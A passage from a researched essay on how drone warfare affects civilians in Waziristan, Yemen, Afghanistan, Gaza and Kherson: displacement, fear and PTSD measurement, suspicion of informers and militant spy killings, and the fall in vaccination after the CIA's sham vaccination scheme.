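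People still go to work if they can. Vadym Lytvynenko drove his mother to and from her job every day at 80 to 100 kilometres an hour, along a route he called "practically a suicide mission". In Waziristan, shopkeepers who no longer had guests in the evening still opened their shops. People seem to give up company more readily than income, probably because they can't survive long without pay.

### Who leaves and who stays

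About 65,000 people remained in the city of Kherson in November 2026, according to the head of its military administration (ForUA, *У Херсоні залишаються близько 65 тисяч людей*). The city had 280,000 to 300,000 residents before the full-scale invasion, so its population has fallen by nearly four-fifths. Mukhina's figure of 140,000 appears to be for the whole region. In Nikopol, officials estimate that half of the city's roughly 100,000 residents have left.

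Drones cannot account for all of this, because many people fled Kherson during the 2022 occupation or the shelling that followed, well before the systematic drone attacks began. The Irish Times also gave the city's population as about 65,000 in early 2026. Either departures and returns roughly balanced during the year, or officials were still repeating an old estimate. KP.UA's report that people were still leaving makes the second more likely.

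The fall in Antonivka's population during 2024 is more useful evidence because it covers the months when drone attacks intensified. The suburb lost only 12 per cent of its residents between May and the start of November. It then lost 1,700 of the remaining 4,000, more than 40 per cent, in about six weeks. Most people had stayed through five months of intense attacks, and many left when the last shop was closing and winter was setting in.

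Some former residents said the lack of electricity and heating made them leave. Andrii Loukin, a mechanic injured by a drone while cycling home from work, said it was impossible to stay without gas, electricity or water. But drones were partly responsible for these shortages. They had destroyed the generators that pumped water from the wells, and across Kherson they had kept municipal workers from repairing 37 damaged water sites. Cutting off services is an effective way to drive people out, which UN findings identified as the attackers' aim (UN News, 2025).

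Older people are the most likely to stay. In November 2024 a district official estimated that they made up 65 to 80 per cent of those remaining in Antonivka and neighbouring Dniprovskyi. Many can't walk far or easily move away, and they rely on younger neighbours who may leave. Valeriy Sukhenko used to fill up the cars of older and disabled people and helped fetch their shopping. Drones then destroyed his house and damaged his hearing so badly that he could no longer hear them coming, and he moved away.

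Others stay because they have nowhere to go. Leshchenko and Nastya both gave this reason, and Nastya also has a large dog. Some people could not get out at all. During the ceasefire around Oleshky in autumn 2026, Ukrainian forces evacuated 167 trapped residents of the region, including 22 children and 21 people with limited mobility (Hyatt, 2026, *Ukrainian forces evacuate civilians around Kherson Oblast during Oleshky ceasefire*). They left as soon as they could, which suggests that they had not been staying by choice.

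Some residents choose to stay in Kherson for the city's sake. They told KP.UA that if everybody left, it would end up like Bakhmut, which the war has reduced to ruins, and that young people would never come back. They clear debris, board up their neighbours' empty flats and share what little water they have.

In Waziristan, poverty limited how far people could move. One farmer lost a house in a strike. It was worth about a million rupees (some $10,600), more than forty times the average yearly income per person in FATA. He had less than 5,000 rupees left and moved with his five sons to a small rented house in Miranshah, where drones still flew overhead. Poorer people also faced more of the danger after a strike. While aid workers waited six hours, the health professional said, only "the locals, the poor" would collect the bodies.

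Much less is known about how men's and women's behaviour differed. JURIST's *UN investigators* reports UN findings that the drone attacks in Kherson killed and injured mostly men. Men may have been outdoors more, or operators may have targeted them, and casualty figures alone can't show which. In Waziristan, the witnesses were almost all men, and they talked mainly about jirgas, bazaars and other places where men met. They mentioned women pleading with them to stay at home, but said little about whether women had stopped visiting one another.

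### Separating the drones from the rest of the war

Nearly all the Waziris who said that community life had deteriorated dated the change to the start of the drone strikes. This is good evidence about their motives, since people usually know why they have stopped inviting guests, but weaker evidence about how they would have lived without drones. The strikes increased sharply from 2008, in years when the Taliban and the Pakistani army were also fighting in the tribal areas, so the effects of the drones are hard to separate from those of the war.

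The way the law schools found their witnesses, and the danger of criticising the Taliban, also made answers that blamed drones more likely. Some interviewees seem to have idealised the past. One called it "a life of no problems", although the literacy rate in FATA was 17 per cent and the average income was $250 a year.

What people avoided is better evidence of the cause than the dates are. An army curfew could explain why friends went home early, but not why they were afraid to sit outside in threes. Waiting half an hour before approaching a bombed house is a sensible response to follow-up strikes, and neither a curfew nor a Taliban threat would explain it. Empty bazaars are more ambiguous because the Taliban were bombing markets, and school dropouts are the most ambiguous. To estimate how much of the change drones caused, researchers could use school registers or satellite measurements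 of light at night to compare villages that had strikes with similar villages that had none, before and after 2008. The law schools' interviews can't replace this comparison.

The same reasoning applies in Kherson, where artillery and guided bombs also fall. Shelling gives people little reason to prefer rainy days or to stop under every tree, so those habits are almost certainly due to drones. Drones were also the main physical danger for at least part of the period. UN monitors attributed to drones 70 per cent of the civilian casualties they recorded in Kherson in January 2025.

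The best evidence that drones drove people out comes from residents who had already lived through shelling. Anastasia Pavlenko returned to Antonivka after the occupation ended and lived there within range of Russian guns until a drone injured her in September 2024. "If not for the drones, I would still live there," she said. Tetiana Kravchuk, who also left after a drone wounded her, said that having someone constantly drop explosives on you was harder to live with than having no communications.

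Casualties in the region rose again after the 2026 ceasefire ended, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). But a ceasefire stops both artillery and drones, so even a full return to the streets would not have shown which of them had kept people indoors. Online lessons and underground wards are also hard to attribute to drones alone, because they protect children and patients from shells and bombs too.

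## Fear, helplessness and mental illness

People in North Waziristan who stayed at home to avoid gatherings could still hear the drones. A father of three told Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law that the drones were "like a mosquito", because he could hear them even when he could not see them. Ahmed Jan, the malik who survived the strike at Datta Khel, said it was as if everyone was young before the drone attacks and ill after them. Witnesses in several countries describe the fear in much the same way, and there is little reason to doubt them. It is far less certain how many people the fear has made mentally ill, because hardly anyone has measured this well.

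### Why the fear does not fade

Many of the law schools' interviewees said they were afraid all the time. Strikes were rare even in the peak year, so almost all the hours any one family spent listening to a drone passed without a missile landing nearby. People usually stop fearing a sound they hear often if nothing bad follows, so the interviewees' constant fear is unexpected.

One reason is that fear of a rare harm is hard to unlearn. Drones seldom fired, so a week without a strike did little to show that the danger had passed, just as one jirga without a strike did little to show that jirgas were safe. Operators might also watch a man for days before a strike, so even someone they meant to kill could live through quiet days first. News of a strike in the next village could undo any reassurance those days had given.

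The second reason is lack of control. In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in one group could end a shock by pressing a panel, while those in the other received the same shocks but could not stop them. The researchers later put all the dogs in a box where they could escape by jumping over a barrier. Most of the dogs that had had control jumped, but most of the others did not. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. *Drones and the psyche*, from the NATO-accredited Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, draws a parallel with soldiers, who may gradually lose their sense of control if they think drones are always watching.

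The psychiatrist Metin Basoglu, who had studied survivors of torture and earthquakes, applied learning theory to drones in a 2012 essay, *Drone Strikes or Mass Torture?* In his view, a threat does psychological damage mainly because the victim can't predict or control it, and its physical severity matters less. Drones can subject a whole district to the conditions that torturers deliberately create for one prisoner, since nobody there knows when a missile will come or whom the operators are following. The essay relies on theory and on research on other threats, and does not show how often drones make people ill.

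A Pakistani psychiatrist who had treated Waziris used the term "anticipatory anxiety" for a persistent fear of future harm that a person feels unable to predict or control. He said that his patients constantly wondered when the next attack would come, and ran for shelter when they heard a drone. Haroon Quddoos, a taxi driver, had escaped from his burning car after one missile strike, but a second missile injured him as he ran. He told the law schools that people felt the fear whether they were driving, farming or playing cards at home.

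Fear of a drone can also spread to harmless things that resemble it. *Traumatising Skies* (2015), a survey by the Geneva-based human rights group Alkarama, describes a young Yemeni farmer named Ahmed who could not stay in his kitchen because the fridge sounded like a drone. He had not lost anyone in a strike. Clinicians quoted by Psychiatric News compare the hum of an approaching drone to a swarm of hornets, and write that its rising pitch can bring on fear and helplessness before any attack.

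"We cannot find a way to do anything about it," said one man in Waziristan. He and his neighbours took precautions, but they couldn't tell whether these worked. Someone who has stopped visiting friends and hasn't been attacked doesn't know whether his caution saved him or he was never a target. He also has nothing left to try once a drone is above his house.

### A diagnosis built around a past event

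Doctors diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) when someone keeps having three kinds of symptoms after a traumatic event. The person relives the event in memories or nightmares, avoids reminders of it or feels numb, and stays on alert, with poor sleep, irritability or a strong startle reaction. These are signs of illness partly because the danger is over, as when a soldier who has returned home dives for cover in a supermarket.

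PTSD is harder to diagnose while the danger continues. Alkarama's interviewers asked villagers whether they felt "on guard" and whether they sensed that their future had shrunk. In a village where missiles sometimes land, both feelings can be justified. The distress is no milder for that, but a count of PTSD symptoms then mixes illness with an accurate view of the risk. The diagnosis can also miss people. One mother told the law schools that she had never seen a strike, but that she shut her eyes, hid under her scarf and covered her ears when a drone passed. She might not qualify for the diagnosis because she had no event to recall.

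In Truthout's *I Saw Pieces of Bodies*, the political scientist Alex Edney-Browne describes two Afghans whose experiences show the difference. Saifullah lost his brother and part of his left leg in an attack by helicopters and, according to survivors, a drone. Seven years later he still had nightmares, sometimes avoided his nephew because the boy reminded him of his brother, and had given up university because he could not concentrate. Drones rarely fly over his province, and he hears one only once or twice a year. His case fits PTSD well, although he also had a head injury that could account for the poor concentration.

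Abdul Qodus, a farmer in Wardak province, ran up a mountain after a drone strike and found his brother's body in pieces. He said that drones still flew over his village day and night, and that he had slept no more than two hours the night before the interview. He may well have PTSD too, but nobody could tell how much of his sleeplessness came from the memory and how much from the sound of the drones. A therapist could help Saifullah feel that the attack is in the past, but could not honestly tell Abdul that the danger is over while drones still fly above his village.

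### Patients and doctors in Pakistan

Besides witnesses, the law schools interviewed psychiatrists and other clinicians who had treated people from Waziristan. The witnesses described fainting, nightmares, loss of appetite, and panic at loud noises. Saeed Yayha, a day labourer injured by shrapnel at Datta Khel, would turn on the light at night and sit looking at it until the drones had gone. When drones were overhead, he quarrelled even with people who spoke to him kindly.

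Many patients saw doctors about headaches, backache, indigestion or trouble breathing. Two psychiatrists partly attributed this to Pashtun ideas of strength, which make it shameful to admit fear, so people express distress as physical complaints. One psychiatrist had treated a woman who had shaking fits, screamed and cried. He suspected stress, then learned that she had watched a drone destroy her neighbour's house.

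Some people took medicine for their nerves. Umar Ashraf had a prescription for Lexotanil, a sedative in the same family as Valium, and said it made him feel better. Saeed's prescription calmed him for half an hour. Others had no treatment, in a region with one doctor for every 6,762 people. Two interviewees said families had tied up disturbed relatives or locked them in a room.

The clinicians' accounts are better evidence of illness than the witnesses' own because psychiatrists can recognise a disorder. Several reported PTSD in patients from the area. But doctors see only people who are ill enough to seek help and able to reach a clinic. The psychiatrists also didn't say how many Waziris they had treated or how many of these had PTSD, so it is impossible to calculate a rate from their accounts.

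How they identified the cause is also open to question. When a Waziri complained of vague pains, they asked about traumatic experiences, and some patients then mentioned drones. In a district with drones overhead every day, almost any patient could have mentioned them, including one whose back hurt from carrying loads. The case of the woman with the fits is more persuasive because her illness followed a particular strike near her home. The law schools' researchers faced a similar problem when several interviewees blamed drones for itchy skin and eyes, often in children. They write that stress can cause itching but that they could not tell whether it had done so in these cases.

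### Counting symptoms in Yemen

Peter Schaapveld, a forensic psychologist from London, made the first attempt to measure how common the illness was in Yemen, where he spent a week in February 2013. Common Dreams (2013) reports that he found a "psychological emergency" and described children as "traumatised and re-traumatised" by drones. His results are hard to use because Alkarama cites two rates of PTSD from the same trip, 92 per cent and 71 per cent, without explaining the difference.

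Between July and September 2014, Alkarama conducted its own, larger survey of 100 adults, half of them women, and 27 children in Qawl and Al Sirin, two villages south-east of the capital, Sana'a. Remote crews flew the US drones there, as they did in Pakistan. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions based on the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual and counted the yes answers. One to three meant few symptoms, four to nine meant that PTSD was "likely", and ten or more meant many symptoms. Seventy-two adults fell into the top group, 27 into the middle one and one into the lowest.

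Ninety-two per cent of the adults questioned feared that a drone would harm them, their family or their community, 83 per cent slept badly, and 94 per cent said they sometimes felt as if an attack were happening again. Among the children, 96 per cent were afraid of an attack and 85 per cent had lost interest in things they used to do. Taha, a nine-year-old who had lost his father, would sleep only in his older brother's lap.

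These figures almost certainly overstate the illness, mainly because of the scoring. Under the manual that Alkarama used, a diagnosis requires a traumatic event, at least one symptom of reliving it, at least three of avoidance or numbness, and at least two of heightened alertness. Alkarama printed these minimums on its form but ignored them when it added up the score. A villager who slept badly, lost his temper, could not concentrate and felt on guard would count as a likely case, even if he had never been near a strike. The manual also requires that the symptoms last more than a month and seriously disrupt the person's life, but the adult form covered neither point. The 72 people with ten or more yes answers are harder to dismiss, since few of them could have scored so high without showing most of the required pattern of symptoms. But a screening test only identifies people whom a clinician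 should examine.

Alkarama also asked the children about disruption. Nearly all of them had symptoms, but only 51 per cent said that drones had reduced their general happiness in the previous two weeks. The figure is rough because there were only 27 children, but it suggests that some children with symptoms could still live normally.

The interviewers also made it obvious what the survey was about. Before asking about symptoms, they explained what a drone was and asked whether people were afraid of drones. At the end they wrote down their own view of the link between the person's condition and drones. Alkarama campaigned against the strikes, had help from an organisation of drone victims, and says it believed from the start that living under drones was as harmful as losing a relative to a drone strike. Villagers who wanted the strikes to end had good reason to answer yes.

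Alkarama concludes that the presence of drones is traumatic in itself. Its main evidence is that people gave very similar answers whether or not they had lost an immediate relative in a strike. All the bereaved men reported distressing memories or dreams, as did 94 per cent of the other men. All the bereaved women startled easily, compared with 95 per cent of the other women.

The comparison is a good idea, but it can't support that conclusion. When nearly everybody says yes to a question, the answers can't reveal a difference between two groups, even if one is much more severely ill. In a small village, people who had not lost an immediate relative might still be mourning a cousin, friend or teacher. Both groups had also lived through the same poverty and political violence, and Houthi rebels took control of key sites in Sana'a in September 2014, while the survey was still under way.

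The survey is more useful on women, whom the interviewers in Pakistan had hardly been able to reach. Yemeni women were especially afraid for their teenage sons. Some said that at weddings they tried not to make too much noise or stay long in a large group. Alkarama also mentions a rumour that drones could see into houses, which made some women feel that American soldiers were watching them indoors.

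### Seeing oneself as the camera might

*The Drone Interface* (Edney-Browne, 2020), a doctoral thesis, centres on that feeling. In 2017 Edney-Browne interviewed more than 20 Afghans, some in Afghanistan and some in refugee camps in Greece, as well as American veterans of the US Air Force's drone programme. She wanted to know how people on each side of the camera thought about those on the other, and did not test anyone for an illness.

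Many of the Afghans overestimated what the camera could do. Saifullah had heard from a US military spokesman that it could see "down to one inch". Wahab, a 21-year-old from Nangarhar province, said his family kept the curtains and doors closed so that the military could not record the women of the house, but that they felt ashamed as soon as they had to go outside. Their shame had some basis, since a former sensor operator told Edney-Browne that he had watched people relieve themselves, have sex and mourn at funerals, and that it had stopped feeling awkward.

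People also learned to consider how their behaviour would look from the air. In one Wardak village, families share an irrigation pipe and draw lots for turns, some of which fall at night. Mohammed, a farmer there, said that if he heard a drone during his turn he would switch off his torch and go home, because a man with a torch in the dark might look like a fighter. His share of the water then ran to waste and his wheat dried out. Abdul Qodus stopped spending the night with bereaved friends, although custom expects it. Edney-Browne suggests that he had to consider how a drone crew would interpret his journey in the dark and the extra person in the house.

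Edney-Browne calls this self-objectification, a term feminist psychologists use for the way women come to judge their own bodies as an observer would. She argues that when the imagined American's view regularly overrides a person's own, he is no longer living for himself. Ahmad, a young volunteer teacher, said something similar: "Life is like being in a prison. But the prison is big."

Her interviews show clearly that people imagined the operator's view and changed their behaviour to suit it. They are less convincing evidence for the further claim that people came to see themselves as the operator did. Amidullah, another farmer in the village, complained that the military thought only its opponents used torches, and said it should understand that normal people used them too. He was angry that someone might mistake him for a suspect, but he had not begun to see himself as one. People can hide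 from a hostile observer for years without accepting the observer's view of them, though the effort may still exhaust them.

The interviews can't show how common any of this was, because most of the Afghans she met had lost relatives, been injured or lived in heavily watched provinces.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Researchers have studied mental health in Gaza for much longer than in Waziristan or Yemen, but drones are only part of that research. Marie, SaadAdeen and Battat (2020), in *Anxiety disorders and PTSD in Palestine*, reviewed about 24 studies from Gaza and the West Bank and found that both conditions were common. They name the Israeli occupation as the main source of anxiety. The occupation includes raids, bombing, displacement and restrictions on movement, so we can't infer the effects of drones from these findings.

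In *Gaza*, a more recent comment by doctors concerned mainly with kidney patients, Mamode, Fernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) write that surveillance drones were in constant use before 2023 and that drones delivered explosives during the war. They expect the drones' continued presence in the ceasefire to hold back psychological recovery. They present no data on this, but learning theory would predict it, since people can't learn that a sound has become harmless if it recently came with bombs and might do so again.

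In Ukraine, researchers have studied soldiers more than civilians. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, cites research that found complex PTSD in 21.5 per cent of combat-exposed Ukrainian personnel. Complex PTSD combines the symptoms of PTSD with lasting problems with emotions, self-image and relationships. Those soldiers had also been through shelling and ground fighting, so the figure does not isolate the effect of drones.

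The same review refers to early evidence of raised PTSD among Ukrainian civilians exposed to drone attacks, but concludes that evidence on targeted people and communities "remains limited". Drone operators have been easier to study, and one large study of US Army operators found that 8.2 per cent developed PTSD within 24 months. No figure of that quality exists for people living under drones. In Kherson, UN and Human Rights Watch investigators recorded a great deal about residents' fear, but they were documenting attacks and did not screen for mental illness.

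Attack videos on Russian channels are a source of distress in Kherson that did not exist in Waziristan. Clinicians quoted by Psychiatric News warn that such recordings may make people relive their own experiences. A survivor checking his phone for drone warnings may come across a video of his own injury.

### What better evidence would need

None of these studies compares people under drones with similar people who lived through the same war without them, and war alone can produce very high rates of PTSD. Marie and colleagues cite a 2002 national survey of Afghanistan in which 48 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men met the criteria. The country had been at war for more than two decades, and armed drones had arrived only the previous autumn. The survey used different methods from Alkarama's, so the rates are not directly comparable, but drones need not be the cause of a high rate in a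 Yemeni village.

No one measured Waziris' mental health before the drones came either, so they could only say from memory how they had slept in earlier years. Researchers could have avoided this problem in Ukraine. The territory under drone attack expanded during 2025, and they could have surveyed towns just outside it, reaching some residents before the attacks began there. They could then have compared these towns with others that were under shellfire but still out of the drones' range.

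A good study would also count the strikes each person had seen, the relatives they had lost and the hours they spent hearing drones. If people who heard drones more often slept worse, after allowing for other factors, there would be much stronger evidence for an effect of the drones themselves. For now, the evidence consists of the mechanism and details such as Ahmed's fear of his fridge, which an ordinary bombardment would not explain. This is enough to conclude that drones cause some people serious distress, but not to estimate what percentage.

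### People who say they are used to it

On the afternoon of 24 October 2012, a missile killed Mamana Bibi, a midwife, in the fields of Ghundi Kala, a village in North Waziristan. She was with four of her grandchildren, teaching one of them how to tell when okra is ready to pick. Drones had been circling above the village for hours, but nobody paid them much attention. According to *Dirty Dancing* (Gregory, 2016), her twelve-year-old grandson Zubair explained, "We had grown used to them."

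Zubair told the US Congress that he now preferred cloudy days, when the drones did not fly. When the sky turned blue, he said, the drones came back "and so does the fear" (press reports quoted in University of North Carolina [UNC], 2013). He described his earlier calm only after the strike, and grief may have sharpened the contrast, but his account fits the theory well. The children had heard the drones many times without being harmed and had stopped reacting to the sound, but after one strike they feared it. On cloudy days, Zubair could again be fairly sure he was safe. Residents of Kherson get the same relief from rain.

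In Afghanistan, people also kept holding funerals and weddings. Shanaky Gul, a 25-year-old from Wardak, said they were afraid and rushed through the meal and the party. Gul Mohammed, a driver from the same province, went to stay with relatives in Kabul after several nights without sleep. Edney-Browne rightly treats such acts as a refusal to let the drones decide how people live. They show how much a wedding mattered to those who held it, but nothing suggests that the guests were any less afraid.

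Warnings may do more to restore a sense of control. A mother in Kherson who checks a chat group for drones before walking to the bus stop can choose a better moment to leave, which was impossible for people in Waziristan who heard drones all day. Learning theory predicts that this should reduce her fear even if the number of attacks stays the same. But checking the phone could also increase her fear if it keeps her on guard. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

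Calm can also be a symptom of PTSD, which can make people emotionally numb. Several of Alkarama's respondents spoke of the "futility of life". A man in this state might truthfully say that drones no longer frightened him. To tell numbness from recovery, an interviewer would also have to ask whether he was sleeping again and enjoying the company of his friends, as someone who had recovered should be.

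A population can also seem to grow calmer because frightened people leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of a town's 100 residents are severely afraid, and that 40 of them leave along with ten of the others. The share of residents who are severely afraid falls from 60 per cent to 40 per cent, although nobody feels any better. This could matter a great deal in Kherson, which most residents have left, though many of those who remain had no means of leaving and may be just as frightened as those who left. It is less likely in Ghundi Kala, since few Waziris could afford to move. Researchers can check for this effect only by finding the people who have gone. Edney-Browne met some of her Afghan interviewees in Greece, including Wahab, who kept his curtains closed. She would have missed him if she had looked only in Afghanistan.

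## Suspicion, informers and the loss of trust

When a missile hits one car on a busy road, people want to know how the attacker knew who was in it. The drone's cameras might have shown who was inside, or somebody nearby might have told the attacker. People in North Waziristan could question their neighbours but not a pilot in America, and many came to suspect that informers lived among them.

Informers did exist. *The Khurasan Mujahideen Seek to Eliminate Espionage in Waziristan*, a 2011 article in Terrorism Monitor, from a Washington research institute, reports that Mehmud Shah, a retired brigadier once responsible for security in the tribal areas, said most drone attacks relied on sources on the ground. But the US also intercepted phone signals automatically, so a man's own phone could lead the human crew to him. Neighbours looking at a burnt-out car could not tell whether a person or a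 phone had led the crew there, and some people must have searched for an informer who did not exist.

### Tracking chips

Many Waziris believed that informers hid small tracking devices, which they called chips or sims, in cars and houses for drones to aim at. Samina Ahmed, a policy analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law that many people had told her that someone throws a chip into a car or beside a house and then the drone comes. People disagreed about who was responsible. Najeeb Saaqib thought foreign agencies employed local men who grew long beards to fit in. Khalil Arshad said the Pakistani government paid people to plant the chips, which the Americans then fired at.

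News organisations reported the rumour widely in 2009, but the law schools could not corroborate that anyone had used such devices. The rumour could be true, since intelligence agencies do use trackers. Many witnesses agreed, but this is weak evidence because they had probably all heard the same stories. The rumour is also hard to disprove, because a missile that destroyed a car would probably destroy any chip inside it.

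The rumour made people wary of visitors, who they feared might mark a house for a missile. Sayed Majid said his village no longer let outsiders move around freely, in case they were carrying a chip. Farah Kamal said tribes were blaming one another for throwing chips, and that the drone attacks had "intensified existing mistrust".

Because of the district's feuds, people had particular neighbours to fear. Umar Ashraf said that people put chips on their enemies' houses to get revenge. In Amnesty International's *Will I be next?* (2013), a resident of Tappi, a village near Miranshah, says people thought they could become targets because someone might give the drone operators wrong information. Nobody in the district could check these fears, but they were reasonable, because a secret accuser risks little and the person he accuses never gets a chance to answer.

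Neighbours who housed militants were also a danger, even if they informed on no one. Fahmida, a mother in Datta Khel, told Amnesty International that she had repeatedly asked her younger son not to bring Taliban into the guest room, because a drone or the army might attack it. He ignored her. Many residents said they put up fighters only because they dared not refuse. One man from Esso Khel said that most people had at first been happy to give houses to fellow Muslims, but later came to hate these guests and could not get rid of them.

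### The killing of alleged spies

In about spring 2010, after drones had killed several of their commanders, the armed groups in North Waziristan set up a joint organisation to find and kill spies. Amnesty International calls it Mujahideen Khorasan. According to Terrorism Monitor, it had a task force of 200 trusted men whose identities were unknown to most other militants. It also had its own informers in every town and village. Villagers therefore had to fear that a neighbour might report them to either the CIA or the militants.

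The killers left bodies beside roads and in fields, often mutilated, with notes accusing the dead of spying for the United States. In Datta Khel in 2010, militants strapped suicide vests to two accused men and blew them up in front of a crowd. That May, the organisation put up posters in Miranshah's bazaar telling families not to help relatives who spied on the Taliban, and everyone else not to interfere when the Taliban took a suspect away. A man's relatives are normally his main protection in the tribal areas, so an accused man who lost their support had almost nobody to defend him.

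Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. A resident of Mir Ali told Amnesty International that the group had killed dozens of people, while Terrorism Monitor says that Pakistani Taliban militants killed hundreds across North and South Waziristan over several years. Some of the dead were probably spies. Pakistani intelligence officials, quoted in the Indian newspaper The Hindu, said that militants had killed at least 30 of their operatives in North Waziristan in 2009. But those men worked for Pakistan, and the officials did not say whether any had helped to guide drones.

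Other people seem to have died because of their jobs. After drones killed some militants in vehicles around Mir Ali, the group killed several car mechanics whom it accused of spying for the CIA. Mechanics could easily hide something in a car, so anyone who believed in the chips would readily suspect them.

The accusations that followed the Datta Khel strike are especially doubtful. On 21 March 2011, four days after the missiles hit the jirga, militants shot four tribesmen. Notes left on the bodies described the men's supposed role in the strike, according to a report cited by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But the jirga had met in the open with drones overhead, so those who carried out the strike did not need an informer to find it. Tribal elders quoted by Terrorism Monitor said that in most cases militants killed so-called spies just to terrorise ordinary people.

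Even militants who sincerely tried to find informers would kill mostly innocent people if informers were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town of 1,000 adults has five informers. The militants correctly suspect four of them and wrongly suspect only one in twenty of the other 995 adults. They would then have about 54 suspects, of whom about 50, or more than nine in ten, would be innocent.

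People protected themselves by saying little. After some residents spoke to Amnesty International about particular strikes, unknown men warned them not to do so again. One witness could not tell whether his visitors were Taliban or from an intelligence agency. Another resident said, "You can put a gun to my head but do not record my interview." This silence also leaves false accusations unchallenged, because anyone who defends a suspect may come under suspicion too. The political scientists Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore found that drones had also spread distrust within the armed groups.

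### Whether the killings deterred informers

The militants' campaign may have worked. Bauer, Reese and Ruby (2022), in *Does Insurgent Selective Punishment Deter Collaboration?*, combined their new dataset of killings of alleged collaborators in Pakistan's tribal areas with data on the results of drone strikes. They found that strikes killed half as many militant leaders and fighters after collaborator killings. They believe the killings probably frightened other people out of spying, which left the US with worse intelligence.

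Selective punishment means punishing people who help the enemy and leaving others alone. It deters people only if they think informing puts them in much more danger than refusing to inform. If militants killed purely at random, a potential informer would gain no safety by staying loyal. The elders may be right that most victims were not spies, and the killings could still deter informing. In the invented town, the militants suspect 80 per cent of informers and 5 per cent of everyone else. Informing therefore makes a person 16 times as likely to be suspected, which is a strong deterrent even though nearly all the suspects are innocent.

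The fall may have had causes other than deterrence. If some of the dead were real informers, the US lost their information whether or not the killings frightened anyone else. The militants were also taking other precautions. Terrorism Monitor describes important militants who moved up to three times a night, stayed away from funerals, avoided devices that could be tracked, and travelled on foot or by motorbike. A group alarmed enough to kill suspected informers would probably have taken these precautions too, and the precautions would also have reduced the number of militants killed in each strike.

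The timing of spy hunts could also create a false effect. Suppose strikes kill four militants on average, but the number varies a lot, and militants start hunting for spies after a strike that kills eight. Because four is the average, the next strike will probably kill about half as many, even if the hunt deters no informers. To avoid this error, researchers need to compare the later strikes with ordinary ones, not with the unusually deadly strike that provoked the hunt.

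Counting dead militants is also harder when people are afraid to talk. Amnesty International found that armed groups sometimes removed bodies after strikes, and that most people in one village would not confirm that fighters had been there. If a wave of killings of suspected spies made residents less willing to tell journalists who had died, the recorded number of dead militants could fall more than the real number.

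Deterrence probably explains some of the fall, since informing had become more dangerous. Terrorism Monitor reports that tribesmen were frightened and reluctant to provide intelligence. It adds that drones had killed no senior al-Qaeda or Pakistani Taliban leader since the start of 2011, though that was only about three months. In June 2012 a drone killed Abu Yahya al-Libi, a senior al-Qaeda leader, at Esso Khel, near the town where the spy-hunters were most active, so the US could evidently still find some targets, through informers or other means.

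### A sham vaccination campaign

People may also stop trusting a public service once they learn that spies have used it. The best measurement of this comes from Pakistan, though it does not involve drones. In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and it wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to vaccinate local children against hepatitis B. The workers did not know the real purpose. They began in a poor neighbourhood in March and moved a few weeks later to the suburb around the compound. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and the *Guardian* exposed the scheme on 11 July.

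The Pakistani Taliban had been calling vaccination a foreign plot for years, and now they could cite a real case. In June 2012, a Taliban religious edict warned that polio workers "could also be spies" and gave Afridi as the example.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) used difference-in-differences to test whether parents had stopped vaccinating their children. The two economists compared children born early enough to have had their first vaccines before the exposure with children born later. They then checked whether vaccination had fallen further in districts with more support for Islamist parties, measured by the vote for a coalition of those parties in the 2008 election. Parents in these districts were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims.

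The main sample contained 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, from a household survey covering 115 districts. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the first dose recorded on a vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable. They studied the vaccines for polio, for measles, and for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus combined separately.

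Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong Islamist support (the 90th percentile), relative to districts with weak support (the 10th). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 60 per cent of children in both kinds of district had their first dose before the exposure, and the rate then fell to 40 per cent where support was strong and 55 per cent where it was weak. The extra fall is 15 percentage points, or a quarter of the original rate. The estimated effect of the exposure and the propaganda that followed includes only this extra fall. It leaves out the five points that both districts lost, so if the scandal put off parents everywhere, the result understates the damage.

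Parents seem to have refused vaccines rather than lacked access to them. Official records show that vaccination drives did not decline in districts with strong Islamist support relative to other districts. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor. Militants began killing vaccination workers in July 2012, but by then nearly all the children in the sample had been born, and most Pakistani children who get the polio vaccine receive their first dose within three months of birth. An increase of one standard deviation in Islamist support was associated with 0.8 more polio cases per district, which equals the district average.

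The study can't separate the effect of the CIA's scheme from that of the Taliban's propaganda. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the two economists attribute the fall in vaccination to the two together, because the scheme's exposure lent credibility to rumours already circulating. Vaccination fell more among girls than boys, which suggests that many parents worried less about spies than about the vaccine itself. A spy could use a child of either sex to get into a house, but the Taliban also claimed that vaccines would sterilise Muslims, and girls were often rumoured to be the target. Learning about the real spying scheme seems to have made people readier to believe false claims about the vaccine. The chip rumours may have spread in a similar way, since people in Waziristan knew that the CIA had informers.

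The survey did not cover FATA, so the study offers no direct evidence about people living under drones. It shows that secret surveillance can make people distrust whatever is used as its cover, even if the surveillance itself harmed nobody. Most of Afridi's health workers did not know they were helping the CIA, so parents could not tell whether a vaccinator was part of the operation by judging whether she seemed honest. Parents who wanted to be sure of avoiding spies had to turn away every vaccinator. The White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again, but trust may take much longer to recover, as it did in East Germany after the Stasi, its secret police, was dissolved.

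### Mutual aid in Kherson

Accounts of Kherson describe much more cooperation, and KP.UA reports that the city has kept its mutual aid. Residents shop for one another, board up empty flats and rely on shared channels for drone warnings. These channels depend on trust, since anyone who goes out because a stranger has written that the street is clear is trusting that stranger with their life. People keep using them even though a Russian agent could post a false all-clear.

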